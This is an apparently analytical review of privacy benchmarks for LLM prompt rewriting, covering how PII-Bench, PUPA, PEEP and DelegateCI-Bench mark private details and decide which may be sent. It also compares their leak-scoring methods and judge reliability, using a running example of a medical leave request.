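Two annotators can agree on what is private and still produce different scores because they divide the text differently. Suppose a rewrite of the leave request drops "Dana Ruiz" and "Halden Freight" but keeps "Tulsa". If the annotator marked these as three separate details, one of three has leaked. If the annotator marked "Dana Ruiz at Halden Freight in Tulsa" as a single detail, either all of it has leaked or none has, depending on whether the judge model counts a partial match as a leak.

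| How the text is marked | Leak rate if only "Tulsa" remains |
|---|---|
| Three separate details | 33% |
| One joint detail, which must appear in full | 0% |
| One joint detail, where any part counts | 100% |
| Characters in the three names | 18% |

The last row counts characters, as *Surprise Masking* (2026) does on PIIBench, a separate dataset with a confusingly similar name. "Tulsa" has five of the 28 characters in the three names. Counting characters avoids arguments about where to divide a phrase, but it gives a long company name more weight than a short diagnosis, even though length has little to do with the harm a leak could do.

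*ConfusionPrompt* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2024), which protects a question by sending it to the remote model among similar fake ones, gave an early set of guidelines for marking private attributes. Each attribute should be as short as possible, and no two should contain overlapping information. The phrase "spouse of the Green performer", for instance, becomes "spouse" and "Green performer". The phrase is split because an attacker may already know one part, and the other should still be protected. Under these rules, the manager, the employer and the city in the leave request would be three details.

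The guidelines still leave room for judgment. Another of their examples keeps "capital of the county" as a single attribute, although it could be split like the phrase about the spouse. A version of GPT-3.5-turbo fine-tuned on 100 labelled questions matched the human labels exactly in only 42 per cent of cases on one question set and 33 per cent on another. Its F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.85 suggest that it usually marked mostly the same words but divided them differently or missed a few.

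Short marks also work badly for facts that are private only as a whole. Splitting "my sister Eva is paying my rent" into "sister", "Eva" and "rent" loses the fact that the writer depends on a relative for money. It seems better to split names and places but mark a relationship or arrangement as one detail. Splitting also affects scores, since an address counted as a street, a city and a postcode has three times the weight of a diagnosis.

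### How well people and models find the details

PII-Bench has the best-documented labels of the four main datasets. Shen and colleagues had several annotators check each item, settled disagreements by majority vote or expert review, and sent a random 10 per cent of the annotations to experts. The annotators agreed on 95.1 per cent of decisions about what was PII. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.912. Invented profiles are probably easier to label than real messages, because most of their details are self-contained items such as job titles or account numbers.

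The benchmark also tests whether models can detect private details, separately from whether they can judge which details a query needs. A model must find every detail in a description, copy the shortest text that expresses it, give its type, and say whom it concerns. A strict F1 score requires the text, type and person all to be correct, while a looser one requires only the correct text. The table shows the strict score first, from runs in January and February 2025. The last column covers texts that combine five descriptions.

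| | One person | Two people | Five descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.66 / 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.55 / 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.45 / 0.81 | 0.45 / 0.82 |
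| Trained people | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The large models already found most of the details in early 2025. An F1 of 0.92 on the one-person descriptions still means that a model missed about six details in every ten descriptions, if misses and false alarms were equally common. On the longest texts, most models' strict scores fell sharply, but their looser scores held up. DeepSeek-V3's strict score dropped from 0.90 to 0.66, while its looser score rose slightly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and did better on the long texts by both measures.

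Shen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores to details being labelled with the wrong type. Confusion about which person a detail belongs to seems at least as likely an explanation, because a phone number doesn't become harder to recognise as a code when the text mentions a second person. The published definitions don't settle the matter, because according to the main text the looser score ignores whom a detail belongs to, but the formula in the appendix still compares details person by person.

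The benchmark itself may cause some of the type errors. Its instructions to the models include an example that labels a person's age, "25 years", as a date or time, while the official scheme puts age under demographic information. A model that followed the example would lose strict credit for a detail it had found. Misplaced boundaries matter much less, since giving partial credit for overlapping text raises the strict scores by less than 0.01.

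Which errors matter depends on what the system does with the details it finds. A system that hides all of them doesn't have to identify whose phone number it removed. But if a user is willing to share their own medical history and not a friend's, the system has to distinguish the two.

The human scores come from 25 graduate students with at least two years of research experience in privacy and data security. They had four hours of training and had to reach 90 per cent agreement with experts on a 20-item test. Five of them then marked each of 500 items: 200 about one person, 200 about several, and 100 of the long texts. Their pay included bonuses for agreeing with one another. The scores are a good estimate of how consistently specialists can apply these rules, but little evidence of how an ordinary user would mark the same text. Shen and colleagues don't say whether the human figure is the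 strict score or the looser one, which makes the remaining gap between people and models hard to measure.

*RedactionBench* (2026) has a human baseline closer to ordinary use. After a brief tutorial, 16 users per document decided for themselves which parts were sensitive. On the 48 documents compared, frontier models matched or exceeded the human scores. Newer models are probably better than those of early 2025, but untrained users are also easier to match than PII-Bench's specialists, so the two results don't show how much models have improved.

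Small models matter most for delegation because only the local model may see the original query. On one-person descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B had a looser score of 0.80 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.85, while a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen scored 0.63. An older kind of neural network that Shen and colleagues trained to tag PII in the benchmark's own data also scored 0.85. A small tagger can therefore match a general model of 7 billion parameters at finding details, at least when the test text resembles its training data.

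## Deciding which private details may be sent

Once a prompt's private details are identified, the main datasets use three different rules for which of them the remote model may see. A prompt that satisfies one rule can break another. PUPA requires systems to protect every marked detail, PII-Bench and DelegateCI-Bench require them to protect details the task does not need, and PEEP requires them to protect details the user's privacy profile forbids sharing.

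Suppose the writer of the leave request has this profile: "Don't share anything about my health. The rest is fine, including my manager, my employer and the city." The rules would then treat the details as follows:

| Detail | PUPA | PII-Bench and DelegateCI-Bench | PEEP, with this profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana Ruiz | Protected | Protected | Allowed |
| Halden Freight | Protected | Protected | Allowed |
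| Tulsa | Protected | Protected | Allowed |
| Eva | Protected | Protected | Allowed |
| Four weeks from 3 March | Not marked | Allowed | Not marked |
| Endometriosis | Not marked | Protected | Protected |
| Eva is paying the rent | Not marked | Protected (DelegateCI-Bench only) | Not marked |

An unmarked detail can go to the remote model without affecting the privacy score. The rewritten prompt asks for leave "for gynaecological surgery" and contains no names, so it satisfies PUPA's rule. But it violates the profile because it reveals something about the writer's health.

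PUPA's rule is the easiest to apply consistently because it requires no judgment about the task. It suits requests like this one, where the local model can put the names back afterwards. It is less suited to others, such as Li and colleagues' example of a job application based on a CV, where redacting the names prevents the remote model from using information it has about them. A system that sends those names gets a worse privacy score even if the application improves.

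### Protecting what the task does not need

Shen and colleagues use sets to define which private details a task needs. Each PII-Bench prompt *p* consists of a description *d* and a question *q*. The set *E* contains all the PII in the prompt, and *E_q* is the smallest subset of *E* that the remote model needs to answer *q*. An ideal system masks everything in *E* except *E_q*, then sends the masked description with the original question. For the leave request, *E* would contain the four names, the dates and the diagnosis, while *E_q* would contain only the dates.

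The leave request fits this scheme imperfectly. PII-Bench separates the question from the description, so a system can send the question unchanged, but the leave request mixes the task and the private details in the same two sentences. Each detail is also either in *E_q* or not, so the scheme doesn't allow a compromise such as "gynaecological surgery".

Huang and colleagues give each DelegateCI-Bench query one set of details that the task needs and another of sensitive details that it does not. A system may remove the details in the second set or replace them with vaguer phrases. Either set can include any sensitive fact, even one that is not PII, such as the rent. The peanut allergy is needed in the request for hiking snacks but not in the request for a script.

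DelegateCI-Bench also requires a system to keep a larger share of the details than PII-Bench does. Its general queries contain an average of 3.9 needed details and 4.8 unneeded ones, so nearly half of the marked details have to stay, whereas a PII-Bench question needs only a small share. Removing too much is therefore a bigger risk in DelegateCI-Bench.

Language models were much worse at picking out needed details than at finding private ones. On PII-Bench's one-person items, GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.627 with a plain prompt, compared with 0.951 for trained people. The table shows the results by model. The runs for the larger models date from early 2025. "Best prompt" is the highest score among four more elaborate methods, most of which ask the model to reason step by step. For the last column, the researchers gave the model a list of the private details to choose from.

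| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt | With a list of details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The main comparison between GPT-4o and people is somewhat unfair, because the human participants first marked all the private details in a description and then chose the needed ones from their own list. Their task was closer to the one in the last column, where GPT-4o scored 0.84. People still did clearly better, and the gap was wider on harder material. On the longest and densest items, GPT-4o's best score without a list was 0.46, while people scored 0.90.

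The list's effect matters for system design because the local model has to decide which details may be sent. Qwen 2.5 7B's score rose from 0.41 to 0.77 when it could choose from a list. Shen and colleagues consider this result of limited practical use because real prompts don't come with such lists. However, a system could first run a tagger to make one for the local model. The gain would be smaller than in the test, which presumably used a list without errors, but using two steps looks more promising than asking a small model to do everything at once.

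### What selective masking costs

To test the rule, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the questions for 200 descriptions with nothing masked, with all PII masked, and with only the unneeded PII masked. Their privacy score is the share of PII occurrences that the masking removed. Their utility score compares each answer with the answer to the unmasked prompt, combining text similarity with a rating by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

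| Masking | Privacy | Utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| All PII | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Unneeded PII only | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The masks behind these results almost certainly came from the benchmark's correct labels rather than from a working system. The paper refers to "detected" PII but doesn't identify the detector. Masking all PII gave a perfect privacy score, even though every model in the study made errors when finding PII. A PII-Bench item has 13.30 details on average, of which the question needs 2.28, so perfect selective masking would remove 1 − 2.28/13.30 of them, or 83 per cent, which matches the 0.83 in the results.

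The comparison therefore estimates how well selective masking could work if a system made no mistakes. A real system would sometimes mask needed details and send unneeded ones, which would lower both scores. The best possible result under the rule is 0.83, because the missing 0.17 is made up of details that the remote model was supposed to receive.

The average gives privacy and utility equal weight, but other weights could be chosen. Selective masking has the highest combined score when privacy counts for about 12 to 69 per cent of the total, and masking everything scores highest above that range. The low utility of masking everything may be specific to this test, because Shen and colleagues describe no local model that puts masked details back into the answer.

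### Letting the user decide

A task may need a detail that the user would rather keep private, and only a rule based on the user's wishes can account for that. Ramírez and colleagues simulated users' choices for PEEP instead of collecting real profiles, because participants would have had to reveal the information they wanted to protect.

For most kinds of detail, a program decided at random, with even odds, whether the user would let the system share it. It protected occupations and languages only 10 per cent of the time, because they appear in so many queries and hiding them takes extensive rewriting. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then turned the permissions into instructions in one of six tones, including "lazy" and "aggressive". One informal set of instructions begins "dont share that im applying for a serving posistion".

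Random permissions make it hard for a system to score well by guessing what people usually hide, so it has to follow the profile. The randomness also produces some odd preferences. In one PEEP query, a US postal worker wants a letter asking for reconsideration of a medical leave claim. The worker became depressed and missed six weeks of work after thieves stole a postal key from them in a robbery. Under the profile, the system may share the depression but not the worker's job or the doctor's gender.

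Most people would probably choose the reverse. In the survey by Ramírez and colleagues, only 28 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable sharing their current occupation, less than half the share who were uncomfortable sharing their health history. The profile also makes the letter hard to write, because mentioning the stolen key explains the claim but also reveals the job.

When a task requires a detail that the user's profile forbids, the verifier is supposed to keep the query on the local model. For example, a cover letter for a doctoral application inevitably reveals something about the applicant's education. Ramírez and colleagues measure how many allowed details reach the remote model but set no target, so a system may send or omit the fact that Eva is the writer's sister. Compared with a rule that allows only the details a task needs, PEEP is therefore stricter when the user forbids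 a needed detail and more lenient when the user allows an unneeded one.

To see whether random permissions had distorted their results, Ramírez and colleagues built a second set of profiles from the preferences of their 43 survey respondents. The share of protected details that leaked rose for all three systems they tested this way:

| Local model | Random permissions | Survey preferences |
|---|---|---|
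| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for the task | 6% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 15% |

They suggest two reasons. First, the profiles from the survey protected languages and occupations more often, in 21 and 25 per cent of cases respectively. Second, many respondents wanted to hide only a few types of information, a pattern absent from the fine-tuned model's training data. The first reason seems more important for the untuned models, since occupations and languages are both common in PEEP and difficult to hide.

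The random profiles thus probably make systems look safer than they would be with real users. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because the survey's sample was small and unusual, and respondents stated general preferences without seeing any of the queries. Someone who is usually happy to tell a chatbot their occupation might not want to share it when asking for help with a complaint about their employer.

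### Searching for the least revealing prompt

The labels in PII-Bench and DelegateCI-Bench reflect a judgment about what a task needs before any remote model has attempted it. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2026) measured this need by trying many versions of the same prompt on a model and looking for the least revealing one that still produced an equally good answer.

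GPT-4o first finds the private details and writes a more general phrase for each. A program can then keep a detail, generalise it ("a city in Oklahoma") or replace it with a placeholder. With seven details, there are 3⁷, or 2,187, possible prompts, too many to try them all. The search works as follows:

1. The program tests each detail separately, keeping all the others. If the answer gets worse both when it removes the detail and when it generalises it, the detail stays in every later prompt.
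2. It builds the most protective prompt that these tests allow and checks the answer.
3. If the answer fails, it creates new prompts that each relax one detail by one step, from removed to generalised or from generalised to kept.
4. It tries the most private of the untested prompts next and stops at the first that passes. If none passes, it returns the original.

For open-ended requests, the program puts the original details back into the answer before GPT-4o compares it with the model's answer to the original prompt. Removing details therefore harms the answer much less than it might seem. A remote model given a placeholder for a date can write "from [date]" in the leave letter, and the program can fill in 3 March. Even the dates, which the leave request seems to need, might be removable.

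Zhou and colleagues ran the search for nine models on 315 real messages from ShareGPT and WildChat, each with at least three kinds of PII. They also used 218 multiple-choice questions in medicine and law, where a prompt passed only if the model answered correctly all five times. The first three columns of figures show what happened to the details in the real messages.

| Model answering the prompt | Removed (%) | Generalised (%) | Kept (%) | Removed in multiple-choice questions (%) |
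|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79.6 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 91.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 79.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 75.3 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 96.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8 | 11.2 | 14.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.9 | 12.0 | 18.1 | 91.7 |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 60.4 | 17.4 | 22.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 19.3 | 11.0 | 69.7 | 32.1 |

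GPT-5 needed the exact wording of only about one detail in 18. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models can work with less personal information. The results at the two ends of the table fit this conclusion, but those in the middle fit it less well. Mistral Small did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4, and EXAONE Deep did worse than a Qwen model less than a quarter of its size. Some of the weakest model's failures may also come from erratic answers rather than a need for the details.

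These results imply that whether a detail is needed depends on the remote model, which is a problem for any benchmark with fixed labels. PII-Bench and DelegateCI-Bench, for example, give one answer per query for all remote models. A detail that GPT-4o needed in 2024 might be unnecessary for GPT-5 or a later model, but a system could still send it without penalty. The need also depends on what the local side can restore.

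Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that the choices carry over between models. They compared the details removed for each model with those removed for GPT-5, dividing the number removed for both by the number removed for either. On the real messages, GPT-4.1's overlap was about 0.85, whereas removing details at random at the same rates would give about 0.73. Much of the overlap arises because nearly every detail could be removed for both models.

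People often disagree about which of two prompts reveals more, so no search for the least revealing prompt can find one that everyone would accept. To rank prompts by privacy, the researchers trained a small model on judgments by OpenAI's o3. The model matched human annotators on 71 per cent of 150 pairs, and on 89 per cent of the 73 pairs where at least four-fifths of the annotators agreed with each other.

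The evidence for the quality check is stronger. In a study with 90 participants, 33 per cent preferred the answer to the original prompt, 31 per cent preferred the answer to the protected one, and the rest saw no difference. When the researchers allowed a loss of one point on a ten-point scale, 43 per cent preferred the answer to the original prompt and 27 per cent preferred the answer to the protected one.

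The search can't protect a live query, because it sends the original prompt to the remote model to get an answer for comparison. In practice, it is useful for producing labels for a benchmark or for training a local model. A deployed system would have to predict the result without running the search, and models were bad at this. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5 to make the choices for ShareGPT messages in one pass, it removed 14 per cent of the details, generalised 56 per cent and kept 30 per cent. Qwen 2.5 7B generalised almost everything.

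Zhou and colleagues attribute this preference for generalising to the models themselves, because it persisted when the instructions changed. That is true of the ShareGPT messages, but on the medical questions, deleting one clause about preserving quality raised GPT-5's removals from 55 to 83 per cent. The published instructions also don't tell the models that a program will restore the removed details in the answer. Without that step, removing "Dana Ruiz" would leave the name out of the finished letter, so there would be good reason to replace it with "my manager" instead.

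### Whether the labels measure contextual integrity

Huang and colleagues present task need as an application of contextual integrity. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) had already objected to this kind of claim in *Position*, arguing that research on language models has borrowed the theory's vocabulary while dropping most of its content.

In their account, an analysis based on contextual integrity has to treat privacy as the appropriate flow of information, judge flows by the norms of a social context, describe each flow with all five parameters, and examine whether the norms are legitimate. They reviewed nine earlier works, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens. Most specified the five parameters, but none tested flows against actual social norms or examined whether those norms were justified. The studies used laws, survey answers or general instructions such as "share minimal information"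 instead of actual norms.

DelegateCI-Bench is open to the same criticism. Huang and colleagues name all five parameters, but task need is the only norm they apply. This amounts to data minimisation, the principle of disclosing no more than a purpose requires, which Nissenbaum explicitly distinguishes from her theory. The two approaches can label the same detail differently. Suppose a user asks how to support a friend who disclosed a bipolar diagnosis in confidence. Good advice depends on the diagnosis, so the benchmark would count it as a needed detail, but the norms of friendship might forbid passing it on to a company.

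User preferences don't solve this problem either. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that US doctors must report certain diseases even if patients object, because the norm serves public health. Norms can also protect people whom the user would expose, such as Eva, whose name the system may send under the example profile. The objection applies less to Ramírez and colleagues because they aim only to measure how well systems follow the user's instructions.

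Huang and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that a two-way split "flattens" norms that vary by degree, role and purpose, and that their framework doesn't cover disputed disclosures or what happens if the recipient passes the information on. Ganesh and colleagues repeated the general objection in 2026 and added that many methods described as contextual integrity are a form of redaction.

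Measuring norms would require a different kind of study. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes a survey that uses short scenarios varying the five parameters to show how people's judgments change with, for example, the recipient or the terms of sharing. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu would treat such results as a starting point, since a majority can approve of an unjust practice. A benchmark probably could not go through that process for thousands of queries.

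A simple label is useful here because annotators can check it, a program can score it, and Huang and colleagues could train a rewriter on it. Data minimisation is also a worthwhile goal in itself, and Zhou and colleagues note that European data protection law requires it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say that the works they criticise are not obsolete, and suggest that researchers describe them as inspired by the theory. That description seems right for DelegateCI-Bench. A low leak rate on it is evidence that a system withholds sensitive details the task doesn't need, but the friend's diagnosis could still reach the provider without counting as a leak.

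## Counting leaked details in the rewritten prompt

Researchers can use a list of protected details to score a rewritten prompt by counting how many it still reveals. They first have to decide what counts as revealing a detail. For example, "gynaecological surgery" doesn't contain the word "endometriosis", but it reveals part of the diagnosis. Li et al. and Ramírez et al. use a judge model to decide, while Huang et al. use an automatic test that compares words and meanings.

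### Asking a judge model about each detail

For PUPA, the judge model receives one protected detail and the rewritten prompt, and answers whether the detail is present. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. For a query with *n* protected details, the leak score is the share of yeses:

Leak = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Li and colleagues then average the scores over all queries, so a query with one detail counts as much as a query with nine. If the first leaks its only detail and the second leaks nothing, the average is 50 per cent, although only one detail in ten has leaked.

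Their results list a leak score of 100 for unedited queries and 0 for redacted ones. They probably set both figures by definition, because the judge ignores celebrities' names and a measured score for unedited queries would therefore tend to fall below 100. Running the judge on the unedited queries would be an easy way to measure how many leaks it misses.

A later version of the metric gives the judge more discretion. It appears in a tutorial for DSPy, an open-source framework for building programs out of calls to language models. The tutorial shows how to tune the system by Li and colleagues and includes code for scoring it on PUPA. The judge receives the whole list of details at once and returns a single count, leaving out anything it does not classify as PII. In a run from August 2025, one user asked in Russian about Coca-Cola's "Share a Coke" campaign, and the only detail on the list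 was "coca-cola". The rewritten prompt included the company's name, but the judge counted no leak. That seems right, since the name of a soft drink reveals nothing about the user. However, the judge can also leave out a detail that was correctly labeled as PII, and the score would not show the omission.

In PEEP, a privacy profile protects some details and authorises the system to share others. Ramírez and colleagues calculate the percentage of each kind that reaches the remote model. Only the rate for protected details measures leakage. The rate for authorised details helps to show whether a system follows the profile or simply hides everything. With Llama 3.3 70B as the local model, the rates were 12 per cent for protected details and 56 per cent for authorised ones, so the profile clearly made a difference. For Presidio, which redacts by type and ignores the profile, they were 39 and 44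 per cent.

PEEP's judge also uses a broader definition of a leak. It is told to answer yes if the information "is present or can be deduced", whereas PUPA's judge checks only whether it is present. The broader wording makes sense because many of PEEP's labels, such as a user's nationality, are themselves inferences. But Ramírez and colleagues describe their judge prompts as the ones that Li and colleagues validated with human raters, and those raters assessed a judge with the narrower instructions.

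### Matching words and meanings automatically

Huang and colleagues count a detail in DelegateCI-Bench as leaked if it meets either of two conditions. The first is word coverage:

Coverage = (content words of the detail that appear in the prompt) / (content words in the detail)

The program ignores capitalisation and common words such as "the". Coverage must be 1, meaning that every content word of the detail appears somewhere in the prompt. The researchers chose this strict threshold to avoid penalising harmless overlaps. A prompt that kept "Dana" but dropped "Ruiz" would therefore have a coverage of one half and would not count as a leak under this condition.

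The other condition is meant to catch paraphrases. BERTScore uses a language model, here RoBERTa-large, to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, then averages the similarities. Huang and colleagues rescale the result so that unrelated texts score around 0 and identical texts score 1. They count a detail as leaked if the score is above 0.3, a threshold they chose using a separate set of development queries.

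The researchers use BERTScore precision, which averages over the words of the candidate text. Their formula lists the rewritten prompt first, which by the usual convention makes it the candidate. If the prompt is the candidate, the score measures how much of the prompt resembles the detail, rather than how much of the detail survives in the prompt. In a 40-word prompt, a paraphrased diagnosis would be a few words among many about other things, and the average could easily stay below 0.3. BERTScore recall would average over the words of the detail, so it seems better suited to counting leaked details.

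Huang and colleagues also exclude any unneeded detail that shares words with a needed one. Without this step, a system would lose points for sending something the task requires. However, the exclusion probably removes some of the hardest cases, such as a query in which the user and a friend take the same medication but the task only requires knowing that the user takes it.

Applying the same test to the needed details gives a retention rate. PUPA has no equivalent, so it detects the removal of needed details only if the final answer gets worse. The automatic test takes little compute and gives the same result every time, which helped when Huang and colleagues used it as a training reward.

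The automatic test may miss many leaks. In a separate check of prompts from the rewriter that Huang and colleagues had trained, GPT-4o-mini found sensitive details copied word for word, or nearly so, in 23 per cent. The automatic test had flagged only 8.0 per cent of the general queries and 4.2 per cent of the medical ones. GPT-4o-mini could also flag sensitive details that the task needed, so the two methods measure slightly different things and their leak rates can't be compared with each other.

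In PII-Bench, Shen and colleagues compare the details a model selects as needed with the correct list, rather than counting leaked details in a rewritten prompt. They report F1, which cannot be converted into a leak rate. Suppose a description contains ten details, of which the question needs two. One model selects four details, including the correct two, and another selects only one of the correct two. Both have an F1 of 0.67. If a system sent exactly what each model selected, the first would leak two of the eight protected details. The second would leak none but would withhold a detail the remote model needed.

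### Scoring the leave request

The rewritten prompt for the leave request is "Write a polite letter to a manager asking for four weeks' leave from 3 March for gynaecological surgery." The table applies the three rules for what a system must protect, using the example profile that forbids sharing anything about the writer's health. It assumes a judge model counts "gynaecological surgery" as revealing the endometriosis.

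| Rule | Protected details | Leaked, according to the judge | Leaked, by exact text match |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA | Dana Ruiz, Halden Freight, Tulsa, Eva | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0 of 4 |
| DelegateCI-Bench | The same four, the endometriosis, the rent | 1 of 6 (17%) | 0 of 6 |
| PEEP | The endometriosis | 1 of 1 (100%) | 0 of 1 |

The same prompt can therefore score anywhere from perfect to the worst possible, depending on the list. The judge's decision matters just as much. The judge can only answer yes or no, so it can't record a partial leak, and if it decided that the phrase was vague enough, all three scores would be zero.

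An exact text match gives a count of zero under every rule because the word "endometriosis" is gone. DelegateCI-Bench's word coverage would not flag the phrase either. BERTScore might, but most of the prompt is about a letter and some dates, so the average would probably be too low to flag it.

Ramírez and colleagues give a real example of this problem. A user's profile forbade any mention of alcohol consumption, and the query, in Spanish, described a friend arriving with a bottle of Jägermeister. The local model changed "Jägermeister" to "a strong drink". A search of the rewrite for the brand name would find nothing, but the researchers classed it as a leak.

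Translation causes a similar difficulty. Ramírez and colleagues examined 100 queries on which their pipeline gave worse answers than the remote model alone, and found that it had unnecessarily translated 9 per cent of them. A city's Russian name in the original query would not match its English name in the rewritten prompt. Because 45 per cent of PEEP's queries are in languages other than English, text matching would miss many leaks that a judge model could detect.

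Text matching is still useful for phone numbers, email addresses and account codes, where a match is nearly always a leak. It could also be used to check the judge, since a program can find any exact copy of a protected number that the judge fails to report.

None of these methods counts sensitive information that the local model makes up. Huang and colleagues report that about 7 per cent of rewritten prompts contained a sensitive detail with no basis in the original query. An invented illness is not a leak in the usual sense, but the provider could not tell that it was false.

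### The share of details and the share of queries

The detail-level leak rate is the share of protected details that reach the remote model, and the query-level leak rate is the share of queries that leak at least one such detail. The query-level rate is nearly always higher, and it is closer to what a user would want to know before sending a request.

The best system that Li and colleagues tested in 2024 had a per-detail leak score of 7.5 per cent. Their 237 comparison queries contain about three details each. If each detail independently had a 7.5 per cent chance of leaking, all three would stay private in 0.925³, or 79 per cent, of queries. About 21 per cent of queries, or roughly 49 of the 237, would then leak at least one detail.

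Leaks are unlikely to be fully independent, because a local model that misinterprets a query may copy several details at once. With exactly three details in every query, the query-level rate could range from 7.5 per cent, if each leaking query exposed all three, to 22.5 per cent, if each exposed only one. The detail-level score alone doesn't show where in this range the system falls.

The paper's wording makes the two easy to confuse. In one sentence, Li and colleagues write that their system maintains answer quality "85.5% of the time" and give its leakage as "7.5% of the time". The first figure is a share of queries, so a reader would naturally take the second as one too. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes the result more clearly as leaking 7.5 per cent "of information".

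On the general queries, Huang and colleagues found that Presidio let through 53.7 per cent of the unneeded details and leaked at least one in 89.6 per cent of queries. Their own rewriter let through 2.2 per cent of the details and leaked at least one in 8.0 per cent of queries. With 4.8 unneeded details per query, about 10 per cent of queries would have contained a leak if the rewriter's leaks had been independent, so they were only slightly clustered.

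One of their results looks like a mistake. With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model, the system by Li and colleagues has a query-level leak rate of 3.0 per cent on the general queries and a detail-level rate of 4.6 per cent. For both to be correct, the few queries that leak would need to contain about 1.5 times as many details as the average query and leak all of them.

### How far to trust the judge

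Li and colleagues checked their leak judge with a small human study. They took 50 rewritten prompts, half of which the judge had scored as free of leaks, and recruited five people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. For each prompt, participants saw the list of private details and how many the judge had counted as leaked, and said whether they agreed.

A majority of the five people agreed with the judge on 43 of the 50 prompts (86 per cent), while none of them agreed with the judge on three. Of the seven prompts where the majority disagreed, five were false alarms: the judge reported a leak in a prompt that the majority considered clean. Li and colleagues point out that false alarms are safer than missed leaks.

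This is encouraging, but the participants saw the judge's count before they answered, and it is easier to accept a plausible number than to search a prompt and count the leaks. The study would have been more convincing if the participants had marked the leaks themselves. With only 50 prompts, the true rate of agreement could also be anywhere from about 74 to 93 per cent.

The five false alarms also do not show that the judge overstates leakage. They came from 25 prompts that it had flagged, an error rate of 20 per cent. The other two disagreements could both have been missed leaks among the 25 prompts that it had cleared, an error rate of 8 per cent. At those rates, if the judge flagged 20 of 100 prompts from a fairly good system and cleared the other 80, it would raise four false alarms and miss about six leaks.

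Other benchmarks have compared a judge with people who worked independently. For *PrivacyBench* (2025), which tests personalised assistants, one reviewer read 100 conversations and decided whether each had revealed a secret. The judge gave the same answer in 93. Both followed a strict rule that counted only complete and explicit disclosures, but the judge sometimes flagged hints. *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark of assistants in group conversations, reports agreement of 94 to 96 per cent on 103 samples. These judges checked conversations rather than rewritten prompts, but the results suggest that language models are good at recognising a clearly stated secret. A phrase like "gynaecological surgery" is harder to judge, and *PrivacyBench*'s strict rule would presumably exclude it.

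Changing the judge can also change the scores. In the 2026 follow-up, Li, Yu and Hirschberg ran the original pipeline on the same 237 queries with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The earlier judge was apparently GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the leak scores before prompt tuning.

| Local model | 2024 run (%) | 2026 run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.8 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4 | 24.9 |

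All three scores rose by 5 to 17 points, but the order of the models stayed the same. The new judge is the most likely cause of much of the increase, though random variation in the rewritten prompts or changes in software may have contributed. The human study doesn't show which judge was more accurate. A leak score from 2024 is therefore a poor baseline for a new system unless the same judge scores both.

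### Whether every detail should count equally

All three benchmarks give each detail the same weight, so sending a passport number to the remote model counts against a system no more than sending the name of a city. Few users would weigh the two equally. In the survey by Ramírez and colleagues, far more people were uncomfortable sharing a passport number than their location.

Weights are easy to add to the formula. If detail *j* has weight wⱼ, the score becomes the weight of the leaked details divided by the weight of all of them:

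Weighted leak = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Suppose the endometriosis diagnosis has a weight of 5, the rent 3, Dana Ruiz, Eva and Halden Freight 2 each, and Tulsa 1. A prompt that leaks only the diagnosis then scores 33 per cent, and one that leaks only Tulsa scores 7 per cent. With equal weights, both would score 17 per cent.

Some newer tests of language models use weights of this kind. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026), which measures private details in a model's written reasoning, reports one rate that treats all PII equally and another with a fixed weight for each type. *GapLeak* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, assigns each category of information a severity from 1 to 5 and sets the weights separately for each scenario. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records a severity for every private fact in tasks where an agent uses several software tools.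 It also judges each fact separately for each tool, since a notification service may need a phone number that a payment note does not.

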